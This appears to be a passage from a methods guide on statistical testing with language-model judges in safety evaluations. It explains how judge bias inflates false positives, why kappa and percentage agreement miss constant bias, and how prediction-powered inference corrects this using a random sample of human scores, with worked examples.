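The rates for raw scores are averages over mild and severe faults, so they don't predict the risk for any particular judge. On scores from real judges, the rate rose to 85.5% for the signed-rank test and 96.5% for the Friedman test. These two rates are higher than they would usually be, because Arawjo deliberately used a different judge for each group in the comparison.

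On scores from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement between the judge and the humans was about 0.80 to 0.90, a level often called "almost perfect". The measures of agreement included quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements most. The false-positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

Bias and random noise together can explain the peak. If a judge has a bias of a fixed size, random noise lowers its agreement with humans but also makes the bias harder to detect. With less noise, agreement rises and the same bias is more likely to show up as a false difference between the models. A judge with a bias of that size can't reach near-perfect agreement. The peak is not a reason to choose a worse judge, since a judge with less noise may well have less bias too. For binary scores, higher kappa did reduce the risk, but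 the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

Arawjo's demonstration with student essays shows the same problem in real data. Six judge models scored 860 essays on four topics, and their averaged scores agreed with human raters' scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66. A Kruskal-Wallis test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the same test on trained raters' scores for those essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06.

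### Why agreement statistics miss the bias

Suppose the human scores for two models have the same distribution, with an SD of 1.14 points. A language model judge matches the human score exactly for one model and adds half a point for the other, which creates a half-point gap between their mean scores. The correlation between judge and human scores is still perfect within each model and 0.98 across all the answers, where the weighted kappa is 0.95.

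Agreement statistics measure the judge's errors relative to the full spread of scores, from terrible answers to excellent ones. A constant error doesn't change the correlation at all. A comparison of two models depends on a much smaller quantity, the difference between the judge's average errors on each.

Percentage agreement can also hide a large bias. In Li, Huang and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), safe-or-unsafe verdicts from different judging methods matched human labels on 69% to 95% of 236 answers. Giving the judge a separate rubric for each prompt worked best, and raised one judge's agreement from 87% to 95%. But if two equally safe models answer the same 200 prompts, a judge with 95% agreement still makes 20 errors in 400 verdicts. If all 20 wrongly mark one model's answers as unsafe, that model's measured unsafe rate rises by ten percentage points. When the models' true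 verdicts match on every prompt, McNemar's test then gives p = 0.000002.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with human raters were not necessarily less affected by apologies and other superficial features. A more useful check is to calculate the judge's average error separately for each model.

### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators often collect human ratings to check a judge, then leave them out of the main analysis. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) criticises this practice and proposes using the judge's scores to supplement the human ratings instead of replacing them. Prediction-powered inference, the method behind Arawjo's corrected tests, uses human ratings on a random sample of prompts to measure the judge's error, then removes that error from the estimate.

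Suppose a judge has scored models D and E on 200 prompts. For the average difference between them, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 30 of the prompts at random, and have people score both models' answers to each.
2. Average the judge's differences, E minus D, on the other 170 prompts. Say this gives 0.50 points.
3. On the 30 sampled prompts, subtract the judge's average difference from the human one. If these are 0.53 and 0.05, the correction is 0.05 − 0.53 = −0.48.
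4. Add the correction to the judge's average: 0.50 − 0.48 = 0.02.

Because the 30 prompts are a random sample, the judge should favour E by about as much on them as on the rest, so the bias cancels. The evaluators don't need to know what causes it. The standard error has to include the uncertainty from both sets of prompts:

SE = √(s²(judge)/170 + s²(human − judge)/30).

If the judge's differences have an SD of 0.90 and the human-minus-judge differences an SD of 0.60, the standard error is 0.13. The 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.28 points, so there is no evidence that either model is safer. With the raw judge scores, E's lead would have been almost eight standard errors. Subtracting 0.48 from every judge score for E and running an ordinary test would also remove the bias, but it would make the result look far too certain, because the correction is estimated from only 30 prompts.

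A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1:

corrected difference = human average + weight × (judge's average on the other prompts − judge's average on the sampled prompts).

A weight of 1 gives the procedure above, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. If the human differences also have an SD of 0.90, the best weight is 0.66, which reduces the standard error to 0.115. The human scores alone would give 0.164. With the judge, the 30 human-scored prompts provide about as much information as 62 would without it.

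The correction can also reveal a difference that a judge's bias has hidden. In a synthetic example by Arawjo, a writing instruction improved feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the judge favoured long text. The raw scores showed a change of −0.08 points. With 15 human-scored items for each version, the corrected estimate was 1.43 points, and its interval ran from 0.53 to 2.32.

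### The Friedman and Wilcoxon versions

The Friedman version corrects each model's average rank. It ranks the models on every prompt by the judge's scores, and on each sampled prompt by the human scores as well. Each model's corrected average rank is its human average plus the weighted difference between its two judge averages. The test then checks whether the corrected averages differ by more than their uncertainty explains. The correction works because a prompt's ranks depend only on that prompt's scores.

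The signed-rank test needs an extra step because it ranks each difference against the differences on all the other prompts, so ranks from a sample of 30 aren't comparable with ranks from 170. Arawjo replaces the rank sums with a proportion that has the same meaning in a sample of any size. Arawjo takes the averages of pairs of differences used in the Hodges-Lehmann estimate and calculates the share that are positive, counting each zero as half. For Models A and B in the invented dataset, 47 of the 78 averages are positive and 20 are zero, so the share is (47 + 10)/78 = 0.73, compared with 0.50 if neither model has an advantage. The correction then works on this share as it does on an average.

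### When the correction is practical

The human-scored prompts must be a random sample. If people pick the answers that look suspicious, or the easy ones, they will measure the judge's error on an unrepresentative set. When Arawjo simulated such choices, the corrected Friedman test's false-positive rate reached 59% in the worst scenario, and the signed-rank test's rate reached 18%. Humans also have to score every model's answer to each sampled prompt, because both tests compare the models within prompts.

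Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human-scored prompts and recommends at least 30. These prompts must not include any examples that the evaluators used to improve the judge's instructions, since the judge will make fewer errors on those examples than on others.

Arawjo recommends a judge whose scores have a squared correlation of at least 0.4 with human scores, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. For paired tests, this has to be the correlation between the judge's and the humans' *differences* in scores, because a judge that easily tells terrible answers from good ones may still be poor at predicting which of two good models did better on a prompt. With a squared correlation of 0.4, having humans score 30 of 300 prompts gives about the same precision as having them score 47 without a judge.

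Adding more judge scores has limited value. Kim calculates that if a judge's scores explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 100 human ratings combined with 400 judge scores can match the precision of 200 human ratings alone. With 2,000 judge scores, 65 human ratings are enough, but at least 60 are needed however many judge scores are added.

An evaluation with four prompts per theme is too small for this method. A judge may be biased on self-harm but not on harassment, so a claim about one theme needs its own sample of at least 15 human-scored prompts. Pooling five such themes gives only 20 prompts. If people score 15 of them and the squared correlation is 0.6, the result is about as precise as scoring 18 prompts by hand. Scoring all 20 by hand is simpler and more precise, and with four models it adds only 20 answers to read.

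### Combining human raters

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's scores towards those of human raters, who can be biased too. Evaluators should therefore hide from the raters which model wrote each answer and shuffle the order of the answers. The same raters should score every model on a given prompt, so that a strict rater lowers all the models' scores equally.

Each answer should have at least two independent ratings so that the evaluators can measure agreement. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two raters agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.48. Agreement at that level adds noise and may mean the instructions are unclear. Atil and colleagues had each pair of students settle on a joint rating, which made it impossible to measure agreement within pairs. As a check, two experts rated 85 of the prompts. The students' rankings had a similarity of 0.66 with the experts',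 compared with 0.44 to 0.57 for the judge models.

As with repeated runs, the evaluators should combine the ratings of each answer into one score, usually the mean or median, before running any test. They should also keep the individual ratings, because scores of 1 and 5 have the same average as two 3s. If one rater rates an answer as dangerous and another rates it as ideal, someone should reread it without knowing which model wrote it.
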